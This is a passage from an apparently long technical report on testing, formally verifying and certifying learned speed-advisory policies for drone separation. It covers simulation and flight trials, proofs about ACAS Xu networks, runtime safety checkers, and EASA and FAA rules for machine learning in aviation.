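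The same applies to the wind, slow responses and silent aircraft that simulators often leave out. Developers can add the factors they know are missing and repeat the test with each assumption made worse. If doubling the response delay multiplies the NMAC rate by ten, they know to measure that delay in real aircraft.

Testing a policy in the simulator it was trained in has another weakness, because the policy may have learned to exploit that simulator's quirks, such as speed changes that take effect instantly. Testing it in a second, independently written simulator would expose some of this reliance, but both simulators could omit the same real-world effect.

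### Shadow mode and flight trials

In *shadow mode*, the policy receives live data from real traffic and computes advisories, but nobody carries them out. This tests the inputs at no risk to the aircraft. Engineers can measure how often broadcasts go missing, how late they arrive, and how often traffic patterns appear that were absent from the policy's training. They can also look for plainly wrong advisories, such as one to accelerate towards a slower drone ahead.

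Shadow mode cannot show whether the advisories would have worked. Once the policy recommends slowing down and the drone does not, the recorded traffic no longer matches what the policy would have produced. Engineers can restart a simulation from that moment to estimate what would have happened, but that estimate again depends on the simulator.

Flight trials test the response itself. The developers of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests. Even with no failures, the rule of three would only have put the failure probability below about 1% per encounter. The team used the data to correct its simulation models and also found several performance problems. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations then led to changes in the alerts and the tracking software, according to the review by Katz and colleagues.

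Researchers, operators and regulators check TCAS and ACAS X for faults after deployment by studying the reports that the systems broadcast every time they tell a pilot to manoeuvre. A learned speed policy would issue far more advisories, so its operator could compare the simulator with reality much sooner. Suppose the simulator predicts one loss of well clear per ten flight hours. In 1,000 hours of real flying there should be about 100 losses, enough to measure the rate to within about 20%. If there were 200, the operator would know that the simulator was wrong and could reduce the traffic while the developers looked for the cause.

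## Can a learned policy be proved safe?

A policy can pass millions of simulated encounters and still fail in one that nobody tried. A mathematical proof can cover every situation within stated limits, but its value depends on what somebody has proved. "Verified" can refer to any of these claims:

- *About the network:* for every input within certain ranges, the network gives, or never gives, a certain advisory.
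- *About one aircraft:* an aircraft that follows the network's advisories never comes too close to an intruder.
- *About the traffic:* many aircraft that react to one another all stay apart.

Researchers have proved safety claims about small networks and single aircraft, but nobody appears to have proved that traffic as a whole is safe under a speed-advisory policy like those over Frisco.

### What the network outputs

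Much of this work began with ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, which advises turns. Its rules filled a table of more than 2 GB, a problem for avionics with little memory, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table in under 3 MB total. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to either side.

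Exact proofs are possible because each hidden unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a toy network makes a drone accelerate whenever 2 × max(0, *g* − 200) exceeds 10, where *g* is the gap ahead in metres. For any gap from 100 to 180 m, *g* − 200 is negative, so the unit is off and the drone never accelerates. This one calculation covers the infinitely many gaps in that range. If the range extends to 300 m, the unit can also be on, and any gap above 205 m is a counterexample because the drone accelerates.

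A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to avoid checking most of them. The program searches for an input that violates the property. It starts with a trial solution that may break some of the on-off rules, and repairs them one by one. It splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only when the repairs keep failing. Settling about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists, so the property holds.

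One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet (457 to 549 m) away and flying towards the ownship, with both aircraft at high speed. Reluplex took just under eight hours to prove this for all 42 networks tested.

The proof is sound, but the property it proves has little to do with preventing a collision. The aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the ownship only about 7 m sideways in that time.

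Six of the ten properties held on every network tested. Another held on 41 of 45 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. The program could not determine whether a network advises no strong turn when the vertical separation is large. The remaining two properties had counterexamples. The researchers judged one acceptable and planned to retrain the network for the other. They also warned that the results were not yet fully rigorous because of rounding errors.

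The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test for verification software. The original checks took from seconds to days. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) set a limit of 116 seconds for each of 186 checks.

Another approach is to find the network's mistakes and correct them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran networks on every grid point of two simplified collision avoidance tables. The best designs, with three to five layers of about 50 to 100 units, gave the right advisory for at least 97% of the points. A small lookup table supplies the answer for the rest. The combined system matches the original table at every grid point, but the check does not cover inputs between grid points. The method also needs a table of right answers, which doesn't exist for a policy trained by trial and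 reward in traffic.

### One aircraft over time

A network can satisfy every property on a list and still steer an aircraft into an intruder, because safety depends on a whole sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft responds. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, analysed such sequences with *reachability analysis*, which calculates every situation that could follow from a given start. They built two open-source systems inspired by ACAS X. HorizontalCAS advises turns, and VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents. Their networks have 125 hidden units each. The analysis goes as follows:

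1. Divide all possible encounters into small cells. HorizontalCAS needed 74.1 million.
2. For each cell, use a verification tool to find every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time.
3. For each of those advisories, calculate a region that contains every position the aircraft could be in one second later.
4. Mark every cell that this region touches as reachable.
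5. Repeat from the reachable cells, second by second. If an NMAC cell becomes reachable, the proof has failed. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no NMAC, the aircraft is safe for all future time.

For VerticalCAS and an intruder in level flight, the third step uses

$$h_{\min}-\dot h_{\max}-\tfrac12\ddot h_{\max}\;\le\;h'\;\le\;h_{\max}-\dot h_{\min}-\tfrac12\ddot h_{\min},$$

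where *h* is the intruder's height above the ownship, *h′* is that height one second later, and the dotted terms are the ownship's climb rate and vertical acceleration. Suppose the intruder is 300 to 310 feet above, the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second, and the advisory to descend produces an acceleration between −13.2 and −11.2 feet per second squared. One second later, the intruder is between 303.6 and 316.6 feet above. A range of 10 feet has grown to 13, and rounding up to whole cells widens it further.

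This widening can make a safe system look unsafe but never the reverse. The analysis therefore has to include every real error, while keeping the ranges narrow enough for the proof to succeed:

- *The aircraft's response.* VerticalCAS remained provably safe when accelerations differed from the expected values by up to 5 feet (1.5 m) per second squared, but not by 6. HorizontalCAS initially tolerated almost no variation in turn rate. After retraining to give earlier warnings, it tolerated 0.2 degrees per second.
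- *Delay.* With pilots taking up to three seconds to respond, VerticalCAS could keep reversing its advice until an NMAC occurred. A rule against a second reversal restored the proof.
- *Sensor error.* Allowing for position errors of 5% of the distance made the network checks for HorizontalCAS take about 100 times as long, and the proof failed.

The HorizontalCAS proof also assumes one intruder flying at 185 feet (56 m) per second, slower than the ownship's 200. The researchers couldn't prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. They point out that an intruder with as much control as the ownship can chase it into an NMAC. Drones in a shared corridor usually have similar capabilities, so a useful proof has to assume that the intruder will behave reasonably.

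*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined the original 45 networks over whole encounters, assuming perfect data, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. The method rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a finite set of values, then works backwards from each possible near mid-air collision (NMAC) to check whether the network's advisories could lead to it. It usually took less than a minute to find one that could happen, and replaying the encounter without rounding confirmed it. In one case, the ownship was already leaving the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

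Random simulation would have been a poor way to find some of these failures, because 150 million simulations of encounters with shrinking vertical separation produced only about seven near mid-air collisions. Bak and Tran proved safety for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet (305 to 366 m) per second. The proof took 32 minutes but applies only to the version with rounding, so an operator would have to fly that version for the proof to hold.

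Manoeuvres that almost never happen can also make a worst-case proof fail, as *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a single ACAS Xu network violates a property. Such bounds would be easier to compare with a target level of safety than a pass-or-fail result, but they depend on how often each input occurs in real traffic.

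### Many vehicles at once

The strongest recent results for groups of vehicles come from simpler settings than city air traffic. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) studies a platoon, a line of road vehicles following one another. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) also covers platoons, but it verifies that disturbances do not grow as they pass down the line, not that the vehicles stay separated. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) uses simulated drones that move between squares on a 20-by-20 grid. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) verifies decision rules for cars and drones, but the rules are written by hand rather than learned.

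| Study | What the tool checked | Number of agents | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Neural controllers | 3, with the proof reused for 30 and 300 | 37 minutes, including training |
| *Scalable Synthesis and Verification* | Neural controllers | 50 | 18 minutes |
| Farooq and Iqbal | Decision trees that imitate the networks, about 1,800 decision points each | 5 | 52 minutes |
| Farooq and Iqbal | The same | 7 | 3 hours 46 minutes |
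| Li and colleagues | Hand-written rules with 37 modes | 7 | 90 seconds |

Zhou and colleagues could extend their safety proof to 300 vehicles because each part of it involves only one vehicle and its neighbours. They trained the controllers together with a local barrier function for each vehicle, which measures its safety margin. A verification tool searched for situations in which the margin could shrink too fast, and training continued on those examples until the tool found none. A vehicle in the middle of 300 has the same kind of neighbours as one in the middle of three, so the researchers reused the result for the larger group. Without reuse, the process took two hours for six vehicles and ran out of time for 30.

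As printed, the theorem cannot extend the result from three vehicles to 300, because it requires each vehicle in the new platoon to correspond to a different vehicle in the smaller, verified one. Letting many vehicles correspond to the same one would probably fix this, since the safety condition involves only neighbours. The proof also uses a learned model of the vehicles' motion. The researchers measured the model's error only at grid points, and a larger error between those points could invalidate the result.

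Drones following one another along a corridor resemble a platoon, so a similar proof might work for them. But the order of the drones is not fixed in advance at a merge or crossing, where nearly all the near misses over Frisco occurred.

The grid-world result is not a proof about the neural networks. The decision trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time, and the analysis put their probability of a collision at 0.3% per episode. Farooq and Iqbal also derived a worst-case limit for the networks, which adds the chance of a disagreement at each of the 200 steps:

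$$p_{\text{network}}\le 0.003+200\times 0.021\approx 4.2.$$

The researchers acknowledge that this limit is useless, because a probability can never exceed 1. They instead simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%. Even for the trees, the analysis used estimates of neighbours' behaviour from simulation, so 0.3% is not a guaranteed upper limit.

### Why speed advisories are harder to verify

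*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit for reachability analysis of neural controllers at hundreds of neurons. The Frisco network has roughly 500 units when three intruders are present, which is near that limit, so size is not the main obstacle to proving it safe.

The attention layer is harder to verify. It multiplies numbers from the ownship by numbers from each intruder and then uses exponentials, so it can't be split into the on-off cases that Reluplex uses. A tool can replace these operations with upper and lower bounds, but the bounds may be too loose to prove anything. A proof for three intruders also does not cover four. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by limiting each vehicle's input to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and filling empty places with constants. Doing the same for drones would bring back the weakness of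 the 2019 airliner controller, which could leave out an important aircraft.

The number of situations to check also multiplies with each added aircraft. A Frisco drone observes four numbers about itself and four about each intruder. Dividing each number into only ten ranges gives 10⁸ cells for one intruder, 10¹² for two and 10¹⁶ for three. The HorizontalCAS analysis made about 18,000 queries per second of processor time. At that speed, checking three actions in every cell would take about five processor-years for two intruders and more than 50,000 for three. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reduces such work by searching forwards from the start and backwards from the goal or danger. Li and colleagues reduce it by expanding only the combinations of modes that the agents actually reach, but with either method the work still grows as aircraft are added.

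Faster computers would not solve the problem of other operators' policies. If company A's proof includes company B's current network, it no longer applies once B updates that network. A could instead allow B's drones any behaviour, but the proof would then usually fail, because an intruder with equal control can deliberately cause a near mid-air collision. The practical middle course is a contract in which each operator commits to limits on its drones' behaviour, such as a maximum braking rate. Each company could then prove its own policy safe against any behaviour within those limits, and an update that stayed within them would not affect anyone else's proof.

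### Proving a small checker instead

Developers can prove a simpler program instead of the network. Like the action filter described earlier, this program checks each advisory before the aircraft follows it.

NASA has formally verified algorithms that could do part of this job. *DAIDALUS* (Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues) describes a detect-and-avoid program for uncrewed aircraft. The program predicts when two aircraft will stop being well clear of each other, calculates the range of manoeuvres that would keep or restore that separation, and issues alerts. NASA checked its algorithms in PVS, where people write mathematical proofs and a computer verifies each step. The US detect-and-avoid standard DO-365 includes the software.

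Some of the proved properties sound obvious, but a badly chosen definition can break them. According to a NASA presentation, they include the following:

- *Symmetry:* both aircraft in a pair reach the same conclusion about whether they are well clear.
- *Local convexity:* if neither aircraft manoeuvres, there is at most one period in which they are not well clear.

Checking such properties helped NASA and its partners reject two of three proposed definitions of "well clear". The checks did not establish how often aircraft would collide, but they were useful because two drones that disagree about whether they are in conflict could easily make the situation worse.

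For drones following one another, a checker can be simple enough to prove by hand. Suppose the leader may brake to a stop at any moment, and the follower holds its speed until its next decision and then brakes. The gap is large enough if

$$g\ge D+v_F\,t+\frac{v_F^2}{2b_F}-\frac{v_L^2}{2b_L},$$

where *D* is the required separation, *t* is the time until the next decision, *v* is speed and *b* is braking rate. *F* and *L* stand for follower and leader. With a separation of 100 m, a decision every three seconds, both drones at 20 m/s and the Frisco braking rates (1.02 m/s² for the follower and 1.71 for the leader), the gap must be at least

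$$100+60+196-117=239\text{ m}.$$

If both drones brake equally well, 160 m is enough. In either case, the follower keeps closing on the leader until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest at the end.

The checker would let the follower hold its speed only if the inequality is true. Before letting it accelerate, the checker would test the inequality with the higher speed and the longer distance covered before the next decision. If the test fails, the follower brakes at once, which is still safe because the previous test left enough room. Unlike the action filter, this rule accounts for the whole stop. Companies could base a contract on it, since company A needs to know only how hard company B's drones can brake.

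### What the checker's proof leaves out

First, there is no proof that the other aircraft will do what the checker assumes. According to NASA's manual, the alerting logic in DAIDALUS assumes that neither aircraft is manoeuvring, but in a fleet with learned policies, any drone may change speed at its next decision. Similarly, the gap rule covers a leader that brakes, but not a leader that loses power and falls or a third drone that merges into the gap.

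The proof also assumes that the position data are accurate. *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, describes an update that allows for sensor uncertainty. In the gap rule, position errors of up to 42 m on each drone would add 84 m to the required distance.

A correct checker, like the action filter, may find no safe advisory. Developers would have to prove that every permitted situation has at least one safe action, or keep drones out of situations that have none, for example by having them take turns at crossings.

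The software can behave differently from the mathematics because a proof may use exact numbers, while a flight computer rounds them. Rounding can change a decision when the distance is very close to a threshold. Researchers have therefore generated code from part of DAIDALUS that detects when rounding could change the outcome.

A checker that keeps drones apart by constantly stopping them would be safe but useless. Its interventions also change the traffic, so delay and NMAC figures from simulations of the policy alone no longer apply. Developers would need to test the two together and count how often the checker overrides the policy. If it does so at most of the busy merges, the policy is contributing little where separation is hardest, and a hand-written controller might do as well.

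## What do aviation regulators require today?

A short checker program that people wrote and proved correct could go through aviation's existing approval process, but the neural policy behind it could not, at least not easily. As of December 2026, neither the FAA nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has binding requirements for policies trained by reinforcement learning. EASA's draft guidance covers reinforcement learning, but the main industry standard for machine learning in aviation, also a draft, does not. For now, a developer would have to agree on requirements with the regulator for each project.

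### Why conventional software assurance fits badly

Regulators normally accept airborne software that follows DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA. Developers start with what the aircraft needs, break it down into detailed requirements and then write the code. They must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. This shows that the program implements every requirement and has no unrequested functions.

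The amount of work depends on the harm a failure could cause:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a fatal crash | Every condition in a decision, showing that it can change the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Every possible outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as minor injuries or a much heavier workload | Every statement in the code |
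| D | Minor | No set share of the code |

Suppose a requirement is that a drone must slow down if an intruder will reach the merge first. In a hand-written controller, an engineer can point to the lines that do this. The code for a neural network is mostly a loop that multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. An engineer can write that loop to the highest level of DO-178C, but it contains nothing about merges. The behaviour comes from thousands of weights, none of which implements the requirement, and changing one alters the advisories in many situations.

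The coverage tests are also uninformative for a neural network. The same few lines of code handle every unit, so a single input can run all of those lines. The developer would then have full statement coverage after testing one traffic situation out of billions.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE's joint committee on AI, describes the same mismatch. Current standards assume that engineers work from requirements, that people design software that other people can understand, and that the code is traceable to its function. A learned model breaks all three assumptions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems* (2026) also concludes that DO-178 is insufficient for systems developed from data.

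Randomness is a less convincing objection because a frozen policy can be as deterministic as a fixed rule, although EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Even with a deterministic policy, regulators lack a way to know beforehand whether its advisories are right.

### How much authority the software has

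EASA's requirements depend partly on how much the human hands over. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, distinguishes four levels. The last column applies them to separation:

| Level | Role of the AI | What a separation controller might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Count the aircraft at each merge for a later study |
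| 1 | Helps a person to understand or decide | Suggest a speed, which the pilot accepts or ignores |
| 2 | Acts automatically while a person oversees it | Set the speed, which the pilot can cancel |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention at the time | Set a delivery drone's speed, with a remote operator who responds only to alerts, or with nobody |

The learned controllers over Frisco would be at Level 3, because the simulator carried out every advisory immediately. A company could add an operator with a cancel button and call the system Level 2, but nobody could review the 400 decisions a minute that 20 drones produce when each decides every three seconds. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and that the role has to be workable. An air taxi with a pilot on board could more credibly start at Level 1.

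The second issue in EASA's series of concept papers, Issue 02 from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA states that the paper is not definitive guidance, but that certification projects can refer to it. According to EASA's 2023 AI roadmap, projects were already referring to earlier versions through special conditions, which are requirements written for one project when the general rules do not cover a new feature.

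In June 2026, EASA proposed Issue 03, which would add reinforcement learning and Level 3 (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August, and the agency still called it a proposal in September.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post that summarises the opening chapters, reports two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In *remote oversight*, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In *delegated oversight*, an independent system replaces the human monitor. A runtime checker for speed advisories could provide part of delegated oversight, but it would monitor less than a person, who might also notice a storm or a closed landing site.

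The proposal also lets a developer ask for an assurance level one step lower if its AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A developer might offer a comparison like the Frisco result of 71% fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than with a fixed rule. That result would need much better support, since it comes from one simulator and four routes.

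### The operational design domain

EASA calls the stated conditions in which an AI component works its *operational design domain*, and uses the broader term *operational domain* for the whole system around it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that the agency treats both domains as a "proxy" for traceability. Nobody can trace an advisory to a requirement, but a developer can show that the system was working in conditions the tests covered.

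For a delivery drone with a Frisco-type policy, the domain might include these conditions:

| Condition | Possible limit | Can the operator check it in flight? |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | Only those used in testing | Yes |
| Traffic | A maximum number of aircraft per merge in each time window | Yes, if they all report their positions |
| Position error | At most 42 m in each coordinate | Partly, since a spoofed receiver may report good signals |
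| Other fleets | Only policies tested together | Only if their operators announce every update |
| Equipment | Every nearby aircraft broadcasts | No, since a silent aircraft is missing from the data |

The last two rows are a problem for the whole idea, because test results from inside the domain offer no protection if an operator cannot tell that a drone has left it. Other sensors could detect some silent aircraft, and an agreement between companies could require notice of updates, but the policy's developer cannot arrange either one alone.

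Setting separate limits on each number can also make the domain too broad. In NASA's two-drone experiment, until the drone manoeuvred, the time elapsed and the time left before the conflict always added up to about 200 seconds. Separate ranges for the two would include combinations that never occurred in training, so developers have to specify the permitted combinations as well as the ranges.

### Learning assurance without right answers

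*Learning assurance* is evidence that the developer trained and tested the model properly. It moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data. In simplified form, the process has six steps:

1. Write the requirements and define the operational design domain.
2. Collect data that cover the domain, and keep some aside for testing.
3. Train the model.
4. Check its performance on the data kept aside, including small disturbances to the inputs.
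5. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. Test the converted version, because rounding can change the advisory when two actions have nearly equal scores.

EASA draws the process as a W. The first V covers the data and the training, and the second covers the implementation.

These steps suit supervised learning, in which every example has a right answer. If a network finds runways in photographs, people can mark the runway in each one, measure how often they disagree with each other, and count the network's mistakes. A speed policy has no such answers, because whether "slow down" was right depends on what several other drones do over the next two minutes.

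The training data also depend on the policy and change as it learns. A policy that brakes early rarely gets into close encounters, so its training records contain few of them. A developer therefore has to argue that the training data are representative by reference to the simulator and the rules that generate the flight plans, rather than by showing an assessor a fixed dataset. According to the blog post, EASA's proposed Issue 03 moves in this direction by treating training scenarios alongside data.

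The requirement to test on unfamiliar data is still valuable, because a developer who followed step 4 would have found out before asking for approval that the best New York policy lost about half its benefit on a new schedule.

EASA's conference paper also covers AI tools that developers use in their own work. A tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently checks its output. Otherwise the developer has to qualify it, which means showing it is reliable enough for the purpose. The distinction matters for adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. Engineers can easily check any failure it finds by replaying it. If it finds none, they have nothing to replay, so a developer who wants credit for that result would probably have to qualify the search program.

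### Europe's rulemaking proposal

The concept papers are preparation for binding rules. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA's summary describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The Act regulates many other products directly, but for aviation products its Article 108 changes aviation law so that EASA's rules take those requirements into account.

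Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and that reinforcement learning will be covered later. A drone controller like those over Frisco is therefore outside the proposal because of both its training method and its level of autonomy.

Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work list the regulations on air traffic management, ground equipment and drone traffic services among those affected, so the rules should eventually apply to controllers on the ground as well as on board.

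### The industry standard for machine learning

Regulators usually set the objective and accept an industry standard as one way to meet it. For machine learning, that standard is meant to be ARP6983/ED-324, which SAE International and EUROCAE are writing. It covers equipment on crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic services.

The standard introduces the *machine learning constituent*, which groups one or more models with the processing of their data. The developer follows new objectives for the constituent, which become stricter as the consequences of failure get worse. Existing standards still apply to the rest of the system, and a deployed model is treated like any other software.

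The August 2025 draft has three limits that matter for separation:

- The model has to be trained by supervised learning.
- Training has to end before deployment.
- A failure may be no worse than Level C, or the equivalent for ground systems.

A frozen speed policy meets the second condition but not the first. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue.

A first ballot on the standard drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is planned for June 2027, so a standard that covers the Frisco policies is unlikely before 2028.

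Training a second network to copy the policy's advisories would formally be supervised learning, so a developer could try this to get around the first limit. The developer would still have to show that the advisories are right, which is the original problem. Copying makes more sense when people already trust the source, as with the networks that imitate the ACAS Xu tables.

The limit to Level C is harder to avoid because a mid-air collision between two air taxis would be catastrophic, which normally requires Level A. ARP4754A, the standard for developing whole aircraft systems, allows a lower level for one part if an independent part would also have to fail to cause the accident. A developer could therefore develop a conventional checker to Level A and the learned policy to Level C.

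This arrangement fits the research on runtime safeguards well, but a policy and a checker that use the same broadcast positions are not really independent. Small delivery drones might need a lower level of assurance, at least away from crowds.

The committee describes its approach as performance-based and treats safety as performance above a threshold, with an accepted amount of error. A single threshold would be too weak for a separation policy, because a policy could perform well on average across a city and still fail regularly at one merge.

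### The FAA: frozen or still learning

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles rather than requirements. One of them separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing while in use. Engineers can test the version of a learned system that will fly and treat a retrained version as a design change. A learning system may change after it passes its tests, so assurance would have to continue in service.

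The roadmap also proposes starting with low-risk uses and gaining experience before moving to more critical ones. It warns against treating AI as if it were a person, since the people who design and use a system are responsible for it.

The speed policies in this field are learned AI, so they belong to the group that is easier to assure. But the distinction doesn't account for changes in the traffic around a frozen policy, which another company's update can cause.

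The FAA still appears to have no general rule for approving machine learning on aircraft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes and examines safeguards that act during flight. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026 to hold regular leadership reviews of certification and flight deck automation. The reviews could keep the agencies from setting conflicting requirements, but they don't provide a way to get a system approved.

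### Who would approve the controller?

The answer depends on where the policy runs.

| Location | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| On board an air taxi | The FAA, as part of the aircraft's design approval | EASA, in the same way |
| On board a delivery drone | The FAA, case by case today; under the proposed Part 108, by accepting that the design meets industry standards | National authorities for most operations, with an EASA design review for riskier ones |
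| In a ground service for drones | The FAA, under the proposed Part 146 | A national authority or EASA, which certifies the service provider |
| In an air traffic control centre | The FAA, which also runs the service | EASA for the equipment, and usually a national authority for the provider |

The aircraft remains part of the approval even if the policy runs on the ground. If a ground service sends speed commands, someone has to show that the aircraft receives them in time, responds as expected and behaves safely when the link fails. The developer would then have to deal with approvals for both the ground service and the aircraft, and the assumptions behind the two must agree.

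The ground route also has its own software standard, DO-278A. SkyGrid says its traffic-management system follows this standard and DO-178C, and that the company aims to be the first with FAA certification as a third-party service provider. This route may work for SkyGrid's rule-based separation, but a learned module would have the same traceability problem on the ground as in the air.

### Drone rules and in-flight separation

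In the United States, Part 108 would replace case-by-case permission for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. On 3 December, the rule was still under White House review, which began in July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The proposed rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) does not prescribe a technology. According to Commercial UAV News, operators would have to show that their systems achieve defined safety outcomes. For the aircraft itself, FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* describes "airworthiness acceptance" based on industry standards instead of individual certification. A learned policy could be accepted in principle, but this would depend on the standards bodies, whose only general standard for machine learning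 is unfinished and excludes reinforcement learning.

The proposed Part 146 would cover companies that supply data services to drone operators. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* reports that the FAA would certify each company and authorise each of its services, with stricter requirements where the risk is higher. Its examples of these services are strategic deconfliction and *conformance monitoring*, which compares a drone's actual position with its plan.

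Neither of these services provides tactical separation, and both could interfere with it. In the earlier crossing example, the ownship's 13-second delay would trigger a conformance alert if its filed time window didn't allow for that much delay. To avoid such alerts, the operator would have to file wider windows or update the plan each time the policy acts.

The proposal would change right-of-way rules so that a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to a drone in some circumstances. Exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, in the busiest controlled airspace, or over the most densely populated areas. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, drones in the highest-risk situations would have to detect all nearby aircraft.

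This is awkward for the policies described so far, because they are intended for cities and learn only from broadcasts. Over open country, the pilot of an aircraft that isn't broadcasting might have the duty to avoid the drone. Over a crowded city centre, the drone would need another source of data, and its developer would have to train or test the policy with that source's errors. The final rule may change these provisions, as the FAA reopened comments on them in January. Ryan notes that the US Government Accountability Office has since found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

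Europe's equivalent is already law. Regulation 2021/664 has applied since January 2023 and lets countries designate *U-space*, airspace in which drones must use certified digital services. Four are compulsory:

- *Network identification* shares each drone's identity and position during flight.
- *Geo-awareness* supplies airspace limits and restrictions.
- *Flight authorisation* checks a planned flight against those already authorised, so it is a form of strategic deconfliction.
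- *Traffic information* tells the operator about other aircraft nearby.

Countries can also require weather information and conformance monitoring. None of these services gives a drone a speed to fly. The operator receives the traffic information and has to act on any collision hazard, but the regulation does not specify how. The operator could use a learned policy for this, subject to whatever approval the drone and the operation need. The regulation has no U-space service for speed advisories that a company could be certified to provide.

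### ACAS X, logic that a computer worked out

Aviation has already accepted a safety system, ACAS X, whose decision rules were computed rather than written by hand. Engineers specified what to avoid and how aircraft behave, and a computer calculated the best advisory for each situation. For its predecessor, TCAS, engineers wrote the rules for when to climb or descend themselves.

The version for large aircraft describes an encounter by the relative height, both climb rates, the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally and the advisory already in force. The computer then works backwards from the end of the encounter, using

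$$Q(s,a)=C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

*C* is the immediate cost of advisory *a* in situation *s*, and *P* is the probability that situation *s′* follows. *Q* is the total expected cost if the system makes the best choices afterwards. An NMAC has a very high cost, while an alert, a reversal or a stronger manoeuvre has a small one.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for an NMAC and 0.002 for an alert. If an alert would reduce the probability of an NMAC from 0.3% to 0.05%, the expected penalty is 0.003 without the alert and 0.002 + 0.0005 = 0.0025 with it. The system therefore alerts. If the probability without an alert is only 0.1%, the expected penalty of not alerting is 0.001, which is less than the penalty for the alert alone, so the system does not alert.

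The results go into tables. In flight, a tracker supplies several possible positions and speeds with a probability for each. The system averages the table values for these possibilities, weighted by probability, before it chooses an advisory. This accounts for uncertainty in the data, whereas the Frisco policies use one reported position as if it were exact.

ACAS X's developers justified its lookup tables by the method that produced them and by simulations with encounter models, comparisons with TCAS and flight tests. Nobody traced each of the millions of table entries to a requirement. RTCA published a standard for the large-aircraft version in 2018, about ten years after the work began. It contains the algorithms, the tables and test cases, so that equipment from different manufacturers gives the same advisories. Manufacturers still write the surrounding software to DO-178C, and the FAA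 approves their equipment against the standard.

Much of this route would be open to a neural policy, but some important parts would not:

| Part of the ACAS X route | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Designers state costs and let a computer find the behaviour | Yes, a reward does the same job and needs the same care |
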